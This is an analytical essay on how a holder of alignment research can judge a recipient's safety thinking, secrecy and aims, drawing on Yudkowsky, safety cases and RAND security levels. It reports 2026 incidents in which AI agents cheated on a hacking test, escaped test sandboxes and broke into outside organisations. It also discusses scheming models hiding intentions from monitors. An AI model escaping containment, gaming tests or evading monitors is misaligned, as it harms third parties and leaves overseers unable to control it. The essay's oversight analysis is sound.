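This argument again depends on the assumption that nobody reads the file, because all of those limits apply only at the login page. An attacker who has stolen the hashes can test guesses on another computer, where nothing slows the guessing down. For such attacks, the former consultant considered any password below 45 bits lost and thought that anyone below 80 should feel uncomfortable. A 50-bit password is therefore fairly safe at the login page but doubtful once the file leaks.

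For AI, Yudkowsky wanted to replace "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone" with statements about which networks a training procedure can produce and what they all have in common. He offered a sketch, but admitted that it still contained too much goal-laden language. A more modest claim, such as a laboratory's "our monitor catches sabotage", is easier to restate neutrally. With invented numbers, the neutral version might have three parts. The monitor flagged 990 of 1,000 sabotage attempts that staff had planted. The model's own attempts would resemble the planted ones. No attempt is completed within 30 minutes of being flagged, the time staff take to respond. The laboratory can check the first part by counting flags, but it has much less reason to believe the other two, so it should direct its safety work there.

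CITP's post shows why a surprise that seems harmless deserves attention. Companies that didn't want replies to their emails often gave the sender's address as donotreply@donotreply.com, although they didn't control that domain. They presumably thought stray replies were harmless. Then someone registered the domain and began to receive the replies, along with undeliverable messages that had bounced back. Some contained bank statements or information about military bases in Iraq. It would have been safer for the companies to notice that mail was going somewhere they didn't control and stop it than to try to predict what might arrive there, even if a clever company might have managed to do so.

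For Yudkowsky, the important point is that the companies wrongly believed the mail went nowhere. He praises OpenBSD, a project to build a secure operating system, for treating any bug that could crash the system as a critical security hole, since a crash shows that the code doesn't behave as its authors think. A commenter on *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* passed on a correction from a friend who follows the project, that OpenBSD sometimes crashes on purpose because it then restarts with a freshly randomised core, which frustrates an attacker who has guessed wrong. The principle still holds, because the developers expect a deliberate crash. An AI developer could apply it to a model that finishes a test faster than should be possible. No one has been harmed, but the developer evidently doesn't know how the model did it.

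The preference for designs that stay safe regardless comes from a conversation Yudkowsky had about how to measure the rate of improvement of a growing AI system that might have a breakthrough overnight, while nobody was watching. The other person thought it unlikely that an AGI would gain power so quickly. Yudkowsky answered that designers shouldn't have to guess. They should make the system suspend itself after a set amount of improvement, until a programmer has checked it. If the improvement takes a year, the check is little trouble, and if it takes a millisecond, the system stops anyway. Having a person ready to press a stop button is enough only when trouble develops more slowly than people react.

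The same reasoning favours giving an AI agent a list of permitted actions rather than a list of forbidden ones. To rely on a list of forbidden actions, the developer has to think of every dangerous action before the agent does. An oversight in a list of permitted actions usually leaves the agent unable to do something useful, which is inconvenient and has a commercial cost but is seldom disastrous. The approach can still fail, because permitted actions can do harm in combination.

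### What developers' safety cases demand

AI developers have begun to write down such arguments as safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends them as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

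According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Anthropic's policy in 2025 called for an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. Google DeepMind and OpenAI described reviews by internal safety bodies. Anthropic's policy meets the requirement to write the argument down. But "acceptable" has the same defect as "too hard to guess", and a case could satisfy the policy's wording without stating any neutral facts.

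In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, called for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

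*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese press account by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. A colleague must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case, and the training team has to answer it. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the training run. OpenAI also wants to track whether models notice that they are being tested and change their behaviour, which would check an assumption behind almost every evaluation. If anyone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security vulnerability, a plan for pausing all affected training takes effect. These are serious ways of checking assumptions, although OpenAI was still putting them into practice. The rules for investigating root causes cover serious incidents, so a harmless surprise might not trigger them.

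Under the guidelines' stopping rules, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, so this safeguard doesn't depend on an attentive operator. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a slower procedure. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, and staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is safe only if nothing irreversible can happen in about an hour. Yudkowsky would advise pausing first and investigating afterwards, though each false alarm would then interrupt training.

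OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) contains a closer parallel to the password hash. OpenAI now thinks developers should train frontier models with no live internet access. Developers then don't have to assume that a model would use internet access well, only that the barrier holds. To test this, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break through the barrier. It concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment) alone.

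OpenAI now organises its protections in four layers, so that others can help if one fails. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail independently. If each layer independently missed one dangerous action in ten, all four together would miss one in 10,000, but if a single weakness made them all miss the same actions, they would together miss one in ten. A model capable enough to get out of its sandbox may also be capable enough to hide its intentions from a monitor, in which case extra layers would add little protection. A good safety case would include reasons to expect the layers to fail independently.

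Writing an argument down doesn't by itself expose a bad assumption. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines an argument that an AI can't cause harm by scheming (secretly working against its developers) if it lacks stealth and situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and its circumstances). The argument did not prove that every route to such harm requires these abilities. The complete safety case fixed this by working through the routes and adding controls. The paper also agrees with earlier work that recommends assuming the AI is misaligned and not basing the case on its good intentions. A case built this way has to hold even if its most doubtful assumption is false.

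Westover (2026) is much more pessimistic in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Since companies are under pressure to continue, he expects them to carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". If he is right, no developer of such models can currently meet the standard in full, and whoever holds the research will have to compare how candidly recipients admit the gaps in their arguments.

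### Whether there is an adversary

Some alignment researchers think that lessons from computer security mislead people about AI. Machine learning tolerates changes that would wreck a cryptographic system. A network often still works after researchers swap neighbouring layers or double its size. More importantly, nobody is trying to defeat the training procedure. Attackers will study a security product that blocks 99 percent of new attacks and soon get through almost every time. But a training technique that produces a well-behaved AI 99 percent of the time will keep that success rate, because gradient descent doesn't adapt to defeat it.

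These critics accept that users attack finished models with clever prompts, but deny that a model must withstand every such attack to count as aligned. They argue that even a decent person would do terrible things under enough torture, and that trying to stay out of such situations is what matters.

One reply is that a technique that works 99 percent of the time may be far too unreliable. A commenter under *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* agreed that there is no strong adversary during training, but argued that a random failure can become an adversary that is hard to correct. The failure rate must therefore be very low. If developers independently trained 100 systems with such a technique, the chance of at least one misaligned system would be about 63 percent.

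*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* goes further and traces the conflict to false assumptions. A companion argument, *Where Does Adversarial Pressure Come From*, gives the example of a developer who deletes dangerous material from the training data, assuming that the network can then learn only good things. A sufficiently smart network might infer what is missing from the gap it leaves. The developer would then prefer the system to be less intelligent, and anyone in that position faces an adversary, even if the system has no hostile aim.

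Critics also argue that security mindset would be an odd way to raise a child to have good values. Defenders answer that parents childproof their homes without regarding the toddler as an enemy, because toddlers explore thoroughly and may find any hazard left within reach.

Both sides agree that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, and that security mindset is appropriate once one exists. The critics expect good training to avoid creating one. Their objection is therefore strongest against using security mindset to decide how to train a model's values. It is weak against using security mindset for containment and monitoring, which developers need in case the training has failed.

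### How much failure to tolerate

Another objection is that it is often rational to accept small losses. A shop that loses a little stock to thieves may be right not to search every customer. Schneier (2003), in *Beyond Fear*, himself stressed that every security measure requires giving up some money, convenience, comfort or freedom. *The Security Mindset and Threat Modeling*, a page of course readings, starts from the premise that perfect security doesn't exist. It discusses how threat modelling, which means working out who might attack what and how, can restrain paranoia about the strangest risks.

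According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Meeting the stricter security standards also delayed frontier research. People get a biased picture of security because they hear about failures in the news but not about the many systems that held up, so some practitioners ignore a warning until someone demonstrates a working attack.

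The security professional in MIRI's dialogue replies that one can't bargain with Murphy's law. A system that has to resist major governments must actually be secure, however unreasonable the effort seems. This doesn't settle which systems need to be that secure. The shop can replace its stock and change its precautions next year, but a developer whose system causes an irreversible catastrophe can't start again, and waiting for a demonstration would mean waiting for the catastrophe. How strictly to apply the six requirements therefore depends on what the recipient builds. A company that wants a technique for its customer-service chatbot can reasonably fix most faults as they appear, but a laboratory that trains the most capable agents can't count on being able to do that.

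### The comparison with high-reliability engineering

Engineers who build bridges or spacecraft instruments also have to get things right the first time, though they usually don't face an enemy. They know exactly what each part should do in every situation they care about. For example, a sensor must report a quantity every few milliseconds within a stated error, and a bridge must not sway more than a stated amount under a stated load. They also understand their systems well enough to predict test results numerically, so when a prediction is wrong, they learn that there is something they hadn't known about.

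Nobody can write such a specification for an AI that founds and runs a company, because the AI would be valuable for doing things that no one had thought of. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, he couldn't have specified how to run a modern cloud-computing business, because there was no such thing. The suggestion to specify only what the AI must not do, such as break the law, has two problems. Developers don't know how to verify "don't break the law" inside a neural network either, and a list of prohibitions has the weakness that Yudkowsky described.

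A more modest proposal is to aim for very high reliability on narrow tasks, for example by making a single response from a model resist certain kinds of attack 99.99 percent of the time. This would be useful because a complex system can benefit from dependable parts. But a system that is reliable in one setting may be unreliable in another. A car that almost never fails on a warm, dry indoor track may fail most of the time in cold rain. The engineers who built a sensor for the Sun's outer atmosphere could test it against heat and radiation, but they could not reproduce the real conditions on Earth, so they had to understand the instrument well enough to predict how it would behave there.

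AI developers don't yet understand their systems very well. So an honest safety case would list the ways real use will differ from the tests, and give a reason to expect the test results to still hold despite each difference.

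## Checking a prospective recipient's security

A holder needs to judge separately whether a recipient thinks well about how its AI could fail and whether it can keep a secret. OpenBSD would do very well on the first test, because its developers treat an unplanned crash as a serious security hole, but it would fail the second because it publishes its code. A secretive trading firm might never leak anything, yet have nobody asking how its models will behave in conditions unlike their training data. The first test matters more when the research is an evaluation or a safeguard, and the second when it is a theory of how optimisers work.

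### Signs that an organisation thinks about failure

In Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a company wants to build drones that fly around poor countries buying and selling goods. An investor worries that somebody could trick the drones into handing over money. Mr Topaz, the head of the company, answers that of course nobody is going to program them to give money to just anyone. The security professional in the dialogue has never met Mr Topaz, but she gives up on him at once because he is picturing how the system works when everything goes as he intends. She thinks that people who don't raise doubts about their own system without prompting can't do security at all, and that taking offence at somebody else's doubts is even worse.

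Mr Topaz worries that a competitor will get to market first and misuse its position. The professional considers this a completely different fear, and a far more common one. By the same reasoning, a developer that talks only about what a rival or hostile state would do with AGI has given no sign that it expects its own system to misbehave.

The company also intends to start thinking about security only after it has a working prototype, because any plan it made now would be wrong. The professional agrees that the plan would be wrong but still wants the company to write one. With a written plan, the company can check whether its beliefs can all be true together, decide which to test first, and later notice when one of them proves false.

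The investor then suggests appointing a special adviser. The professional compares this to building a house while touching the bricks only with tweezers, because an adviser has to win an argument for every change. For a new kind of secure operating system, she would want three experienced security professionals working full-time with high authority, one of them a cofounder.

Her last sign is that a project has made sacrifices for security. OpenBSD can't do a tenth of what Ubuntu, a popular general-purpose system, can do, because its developers couldn't review that much code with the same care. She also expects a cautious project in new territory to need at least two more years or 50 percent more time than a careless one, whichever is less, and calls even that very optimistic. A recipient that has never dropped a feature or missed a deadline because of safety work has probably not done much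 of it.

A holder can turn these signs into questions and requests for documents:

| What to ask or request | Encouraging answer | Discouraging answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What worries you most about the system you are building now? | A specific failure the holder had not mentioned, and how the staff would notice it | A competitor, bad publicity, or praise for the safety team |
| The safety case or safety plan for a current model, with its earlier versions | Assumptions that somebody could check, and revisions where one proved false | A plan to write a plan, or a document that has never changed |
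| Who can stop a training run or a release, and when did they last do it? | A named senior person, a date and a reason | A committee that makes recommendations |
| What have you given up for safety? | Something that cost money or time | Only measures that cost nothing |
| The record of a recent surprise that did no harm | An investigation into which belief was wrong | No such record |

The first question works best if the holder asks several people separately, including engineers outside the safety team, before explaining what it is looking for. Otherwise, any doubts they raise will have been prompted. For the documents, the holder can start with developers' published safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.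 A policy only shows what a company has promised, so the holder still needs internal records that show somebody applying it.

These signs all come from a fictional conversation, and Yudkowsky gives no data on whether organisations that show them have fewer failures. They are also easier to fake once everyone knows the list. A release delayed by a safety problem is harder to fake than a worried tone of voice, so a holder should give the most weight to answers it can check against past events.

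### Three levels of alignment mindset

"Alignment mindset" is Yudkowsky's name for security mindset combined with an understanding of how AI systems think. He described three levels of it in 2017:

| Level | Leaders | Technical work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token | At least some vaguely understand that an AI won't automatically do what the boss wants | The project has hired people who at least appear to work on the problem technically |
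| Improving | They have ordinary paranoia about AI, expect alignment to take some extra effort, and know that some uses of a first AGI would be less safe than others | The safety team's results are neither obvious nor wrong |
| Adequate | They see building an AGI as mostly a matter of aligning it, and everyone expects this to be extremely hard and dangerous | The technical lead has full security mindset, has already devised deep new safety measures, and has almost unlimited influence; the project has written down its assumptions in neutral terms and monitors whether they are true |

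On this scale, a company with a competent safety team and leaders who take the risks fairly seriously gets only the middle grade, though that may be enough for a recipient that builds nothing very dangerous. The top grade partly measures agreement with Yudkowsky's strategy. He required an adequate project to aim for the least powerful AGI that could stop the next project from destroying the world, and a careful developer might reject that aim for good reasons. The requirement to write down assumptions and keep checking them does not depend on his strategy, and a holder of the research can verify that a recipient meets it by reading the recipient's documents.

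### Why the holder may misjudge what it sees

Paul Graham, an essayist and start-up investor, noticed a difficulty that Yudkowsky calls the Design Paradox. People with good taste in design can recognise it in others, but most chief executives lack it and so can't tell whom to hire. In the dialogue's example, Samsung can't simply recruit somebody as talented as Steve Jobs, because its executives would choose a man in a suit who was good at pretending to be Jobs.

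People who aren't security experts can mistake bad security for good. Many websites insist that a password contain capitals, digits and punctuation, so they accept "Password1!" and reject a string of four random words, which is much harder to guess. A security professional can tell from this rule that whoever set up the login system was copying impressive-looking mistakes. Customers, investors and the people who run the website find the rule reassuring.

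A holder is in the investors' position. Its researchers may understand their own result better than anyone and still know little about how a large company trains and guards its models. They may mistake fluency in alignment vocabulary for competence. They may have friends at the recipient whom they have good reason to think honest, but honest people can be bad at noticing how a system will fail.

Yudkowsky's answer was that any new project with adequate alignment mindset would essentially have to come about through trusting him or Nate Soares, though he made a partial exception for Paul Christiano. This doesn't help a holder that is unsure whether to trust their judgement, because it now has to recognise a good judge instead of a good organisation. His more practical advice was to look for the first person to consult among the best people in computer security, not in machine learning.

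A commenter under *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* described how one large maker of medical equipment escaped the paradox. It made a former developer its head of security, paid for his training, sent him to hackers' conferences and let him hire consultants. After some years he could judge the consultants' work and recruit real experts. A holder considering a request doesn't have years, but it could borrow someone who has already been through this process. The commenter also knew of a second company whose security staff learned the same skills, grew tired of having no influence and left. This makes a prospective recipient's former security staff worth interviewing, since they can say whether anyone there listened to them.

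Another commenter proposed opening a copy of the system to the public and paying anyone who breaks it. The holder would then only have to see whether somebody succeeded, which takes no special taste. But a reply pointed out that companies often refuse to pay for a flaw that the person in charge considers unimportant. It would help to agree in advance on what counts as a break and to let somebody outside the company decide.

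The holder can also describe one of its own published methods and ask the recipient's engineers how they would expect it to go wrong. The holder already knows where the method failed, so it can judge their answers. Engineers who find the known weaknesses, or a new one, have shown some of the relevant skill. It is a warning sign if they ask only how soon they could put the method into a product. However, this tests only a few individuals, who may not be the ones making the decisions.

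Published assessments are an easier way to get outside judgement. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and the lead in five of six domains, while OpenAI led in risk assessment. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. An index like this can help decide which recipients to question most closely. It can't show that a company with a good grade is safe enough to receive a particular result, and Anthropic ranked first partly because it was transparent, which has little to do with how well it keeps secrets.

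Tests by outsiders go deeper. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and supplied unpublished information on how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and each approved which of its unpublished information could be made public. A holder negotiating with one of these developers could ask to see that developer's private report. The developer may have innocent reasons to refuse, but it can't claim that no such report exists.

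### Whether it can keep a secret

Yudkowsky set the same three levels for closure and operational security.

| Level | Closure | Operational security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token | Everyone accepts that some colleagues want to keep some ideas secret, and a researcher can decline to publish at moderate personal cost | Random people can't wander through the building |
| Improving | People who understand the need for secrecy form a closed group, with the leaders' approval | A little brother couldn't steal the work; the project encrypts its files, and members of the closed group sign confidentiality agreements |
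| Adequate | Everyone on the project agrees with closure, and information stays with those who need it | Major governments can't quietly steal the work without an unusual effort; all members pass screening like that for a government security clearance, and the code runs in a guarded room with no outside connection |

In an organisation at the token level of closure, somebody always objects to withholding an idea, saying that another group will publish a similar one in six months anyway, and suspects anyone who disagrees of vanity. The holder of the research can find out whether a prospective recipient is still at this level by asking when one of its researchers last chose not to publish a result, and how that affected the researcher's career.

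Yudkowsky expects a merged project to fall to the level of its weaker half, and operational security shows why. If one project screens its employees thoroughly and the other relies on confidentiality agreements, the merged project will include some unscreened people. Contractors and partners who receive the result through the recipient can weaken security in the same way, so the holder has to ask about them too.

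*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), from the American research organisation RAND, sets out a more exact scale with five levels, each describing the attacker that a system can probably stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extends the scale from weights to ideas, such as training methods and technical know-how. The extended scale is closer to what a holder needs, because an alignment result is usually an idea.

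| Level | The attacker it should stop | Examples of what it requires for protecting ideas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | One person with some expertise, a few days and up to $1,000 | Basic measures, such as a second proof of identity at login |
| 2 | One capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; a set procedure for staff who leave |
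| 3 | Ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, screening of new staff, monitoring for unusual behaviour, no personal devices for research |
| 4 | A hundred people with a year, up to $10 million and a state's resources | Two people present for access to the most sensitive ideas, no outside AI coding assistants, restrictions on travel |
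| 5 | A thousand people with several years, up to $1 billion and skills ahead of anything public | Government-style clearance, no remote work, living quarters on site |

A level 4 system is defined as one that can "likely" stop most such operations, while the definition of level 5, the highest, requires only a plausible claim that the system does. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first version of a standard for level 5, came out only in May 2026.

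Ideas are harder to protect than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its ideas are spread across documents, laptops and people's heads, and a short conversation may be enough to pass one on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example that someone who had stolen the core techniques of RLHF before publication would not have gained a finished model, but could have made every later model more usable and better aligned. They also note that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its ideas at level 2. So when a recipient says it is at level 3 or 4, the holder should ask which of the recipient's assets that level covers.

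The 2026 scale is based on a literature review and the judgement of 20 specialists, whom RAND consulted around a workshop in May 2025, rather than on a count of actual leaks. The specialists largely agreed about the first two levels and the importance of staff, but disagreed about expensive physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Those from intelligence work mostly thought these measures essential against foreign states, while some from computer security doubted they were worth the money.

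### Where developers stood in 2025 and 2026

AI companies do not announce their security level. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, the speaker said this information is "not publicly stated anywhere" and gave a personal estimate. In 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended levels from roughly RAND's level 2 to level 4, depending on how capable a model became. Such a recommendation shows what level a company thinks it will need, which may be higher than the level it has reached.

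*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the leading developers at about level 3, which should be enough to disrupt criminal gangs and insiders but not a determined state. It also gives reasons to think this rating may be too high. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole private information about its technology. In April 2026, unauthorised users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access given to a contractor, on the day the company began a limited release. A contractor with a login is close to being an insider, and level 3 is meant to protect against insiders.

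If these companies protect their weights at roughly level 3, a cautious holder should assume they protect ideas less well until the recipient shows otherwise. On that assumption, none of them can safely be given a result that would be disastrous if a foreign intelligence service obtained it. But good practice at level 2 or 3 makes a considerable difference against a curious competitor or a careless employee.

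### Questions about people, owners and governments

The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about people. They thought that even the weakest attackers could exploit stolen passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, because these attacks depend on the defender's mistakes. Employees also give things away without meaning to, at conferences or over a drink. A holder should therefore begin with dull questions:

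| What to ask or request | Encouraging answer | Discouraging answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who would see the result, contractors included? | A short list of names, with a reason for each | "The research team" |
| The rules for classifying documents, and a recent access log | A separate compartment for the result, and a log that shows refusals | A shared drive that every employee can search |
| Which AI systems could read it, and could any train on it? | Named systems, and a way to exclude the result | Company-wide assistants that read everything |
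| How many people in the relevant team left in the past two years, and how? | Low numbers, and an exit procedure that covers access and devices | A general confidentiality clause in the contract |
| Who would control the result after a sale or a change of leadership? | A written answer that the board has approved | Nobody has considered it |
| Which governments could demand it, and could you tell us? | Specific laws, and legal advice on them | A promise to refuse |

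The question about AI systems is newer than the others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access may show restricted material to somebody who has no right to see it. This can happen even in a company that compartmentalises information well among its human staff.

Departures are the hardest of these risks to remove. An exit procedure can recover a laptop and close an account, but the departing researcher still remembers the idea. If the result fits into a few sentences, how many people will know it and how often such people leave matter more than the quality of the procedure. The holder can also ask where recent leavers went, because a team that regularly loses members to one competitor is in effect sharing its research with that competitor.

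A sale can pass the result to an organisation that the holder would have refused. Yudkowsky's levels for trustworthy command suggest what to look for. At his improving level, a legal contract moves control of the research from the board to the closed group that understands alignment. At the adequate level, the whole board understands the danger and would not object if the technical leaders had prepared to erase the disks in case the board suddenly decided to release everything. Few companies would agree to the second arrangement for their own AI, but they might agree more easily for a single result from outside.

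A recipient that is well defended against foreign spies may have an unusually close relationship with its own government. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that some security measures at levels 4 and 5 may be impossible without government help, and Yudkowsky doubted that a project could get military-grade security without ending up under people he did not trust to serve the common good. The holder therefore has to decide whether it fears foreign spies or the recipient's government more for the particular result. A recipient's promise to refuse official demands offers little assurance, because the law may prevent the recipient from keeping it or even from disclosing that it has received a demand.

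### The incidents of 2026

A holder can compare the assumption of two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, that their test environments were sealed off with what happened in the summer of 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test of their hacking skills. At Anthropic, Claude models reached the open internet from test environments and then got into outside organisations' systems. Somebody could have tested whether the environments were sealed off without knowing anything about the models' intentions.

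The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's August technical report. OpenAI published its full account on 26 August, the same day as reports by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. By then OpenAI had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it later drew up the plans for safety cases and for training without live internet access.

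Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. Anthropic wrote at the end of August that it had halted external tests of hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. METR has also been investigating these incidents.

OpenAI responded clearly faster in September than in July, but the barrier had again failed. An agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, and the company stopped the run. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI had reported the event by 25 September and said that it would pause other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press connected the pause with earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

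A holder that applies the earlier questions to these events gets a mixed result. Both companies relied on a false assumption, and in July OpenAI's monitoring did worse than the victim's. Afterwards both sacrificed training or testing time and let outsiders investigate. The most useful follow-up question is how long it now takes for any employee to find out that an agent has left its environment.

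A lack of reported incidents is not enough reason to prefer a company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of similar admissions after the Hugging Face attack, so some companies may have found incidents only because they started to look. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, though the number depends on what one counts. A recipient that reports no incidents should be able to explain how it would have noticed one.

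The incidents also connect the two halves of the check, because an agent that can read internal documents and escape its environment could leak a confidential result. None of these reports describes such a leak, but a recipient assessing its secrecy now has to consider its agents as well as its people and networks.

### What embedded evaluators could show

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Before that, outsiders had mostly tested finished models. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of the model's autonomy, deception and hacking skills, among other things. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier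 in development. Some of the worst risks appear while a company is using a model internally, and many depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures. Apollo's business is evaluating AI models, so it gains from this conclusion, but the dates of the incidents support it.

Evaluators inside a recipient company could help the holder judge how the recipient thinks about failure. They can watch whether staff raise doubts unprompted and whether anyone acts on them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's own safety claims, which is close to checking the assumptions in a safety case. Evaluators also partly solve the Design Paradox, since they have expertise the holder may lack. They are less help with secrecy, because they are mainly there to study models, safeguards and monitoring.

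Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team this access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is an awkward choice by that standard because, according to Tom's Guide, Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A holder should therefore give more weight to METR's findings than to Accenture's.

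METR's team may be too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", since they would spend most of their time reading. He notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. If he is right, a serious problem that METR finds is still strong evidence, but finding none is only weak evidence about the parts of the company it never reached.

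OpenAI moved later and on narrower terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four assessors:

- Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safety controls.
- METR will make two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning.
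- Transluce, which studies the behaviour of AI systems, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish what it finds.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Apollo's terms support his argument. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Apollo may examine only agreed claims, models and periods, and may talk only to employees OpenAI has authorised. OpenAI can withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it is unflattering. The UA.News article gives no starting date for Apollo's pilot.

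A dispute at OpenAI shows how the two halves of a security check can conflict. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this. A holder that cares mainly about secrecy might welcome this enforcement. But if the two are right, employees have learned not to raise doubts with outsiders, and evaluators will learn less from them. An outsider can't tell which account is correct, so a holder should ask the evaluators as well as the company.

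The evaluators should be able to answer at least part of such a question. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions for Transluce's staff. A holder can read these statements before the findings, then ask the evaluators what they requested and did not get.

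## Checking a recipient's commitment to the common good

Embedded evaluators can find out whether a developer controls its models, but not what it will do with a model that works as intended. Suppose a holder has a training method that makes AI agents follow complicated instructions faithfully for weeks, and gives it to a company with excellent security and candid safety cases. The company sells agents to a government that uses them to track its critics, and the agents never malfunction. The holder was right about the company's competence, but the method did more harm because it worked well. This is the bad principal problem, and only a check of the recipient's aims could have caught it.

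### Why the first developer's aims might matter so much

Intentions matter in Yudkowsky's 2017 draft on operational adequacy because he expected one project to end up with a veto over everyone else. The designers of the first AGI would have given up some capability to keep it understandable, so it could not defend itself against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Its operators would therefore have to stop anybody from building one. They would have to watch other projects so closely that running any further AGI work on the original system would be simpler. Every later use, such as enhancing human intelligence, would then need the operators' approval. If their values were bad or merely narrow, the loss could be permanent.

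He thought the same would follow if several projects had AGI but someone had to monitor them tightly. The argument is weaker if developers stay close together and nobody gains such a veto. A recipient with narrow aims could still do harm, but others could resist it. So the holder should ask more about a recipient's intentions when sharing its result might put that recipient far ahead.

### Levels of commitment and command

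Yudkowsky divided the common good into a short-term part, the welfare of people alive today, and a long-term part, which he called "transhumanist astronomical goods". These are the enormous benefits he expects if people use technology to enhance themselves and their civilisation spreads through space. He graded commitment to the common good separately from trustworthy command.

| Level | Common good commitment | Trustworthy command |
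| --- | --- | --- |
| Token | Nobody openly praises dictatorship with themselves as dictator; the project doesn't answer directly to Trump or Putin; people make vague remarks about democracy and sharing the gains | Power is not in the hands of people who oppose the very idea of alignment or want an AGI in every household |
| Improving | Leaders and staff explicitly favour being nice to people and eventually building a good civilisation beyond Earth; they would release a cancer cure if they had one and could do so | A contract gives control of the research to the group that understands alignment, and not to the board |
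| Adequate | They are committed to something like "coherent extrapolated volition" in the long run, and to preserving values and the rights of sentient beings; in the short run they put avoiding disaster before their own good ideas | The whole board understands the danger and would accept preparations to erase the disks if it suddenly tried to release the AI |
| Excellent | No such level | No local authority could step in and undo the safety measures |

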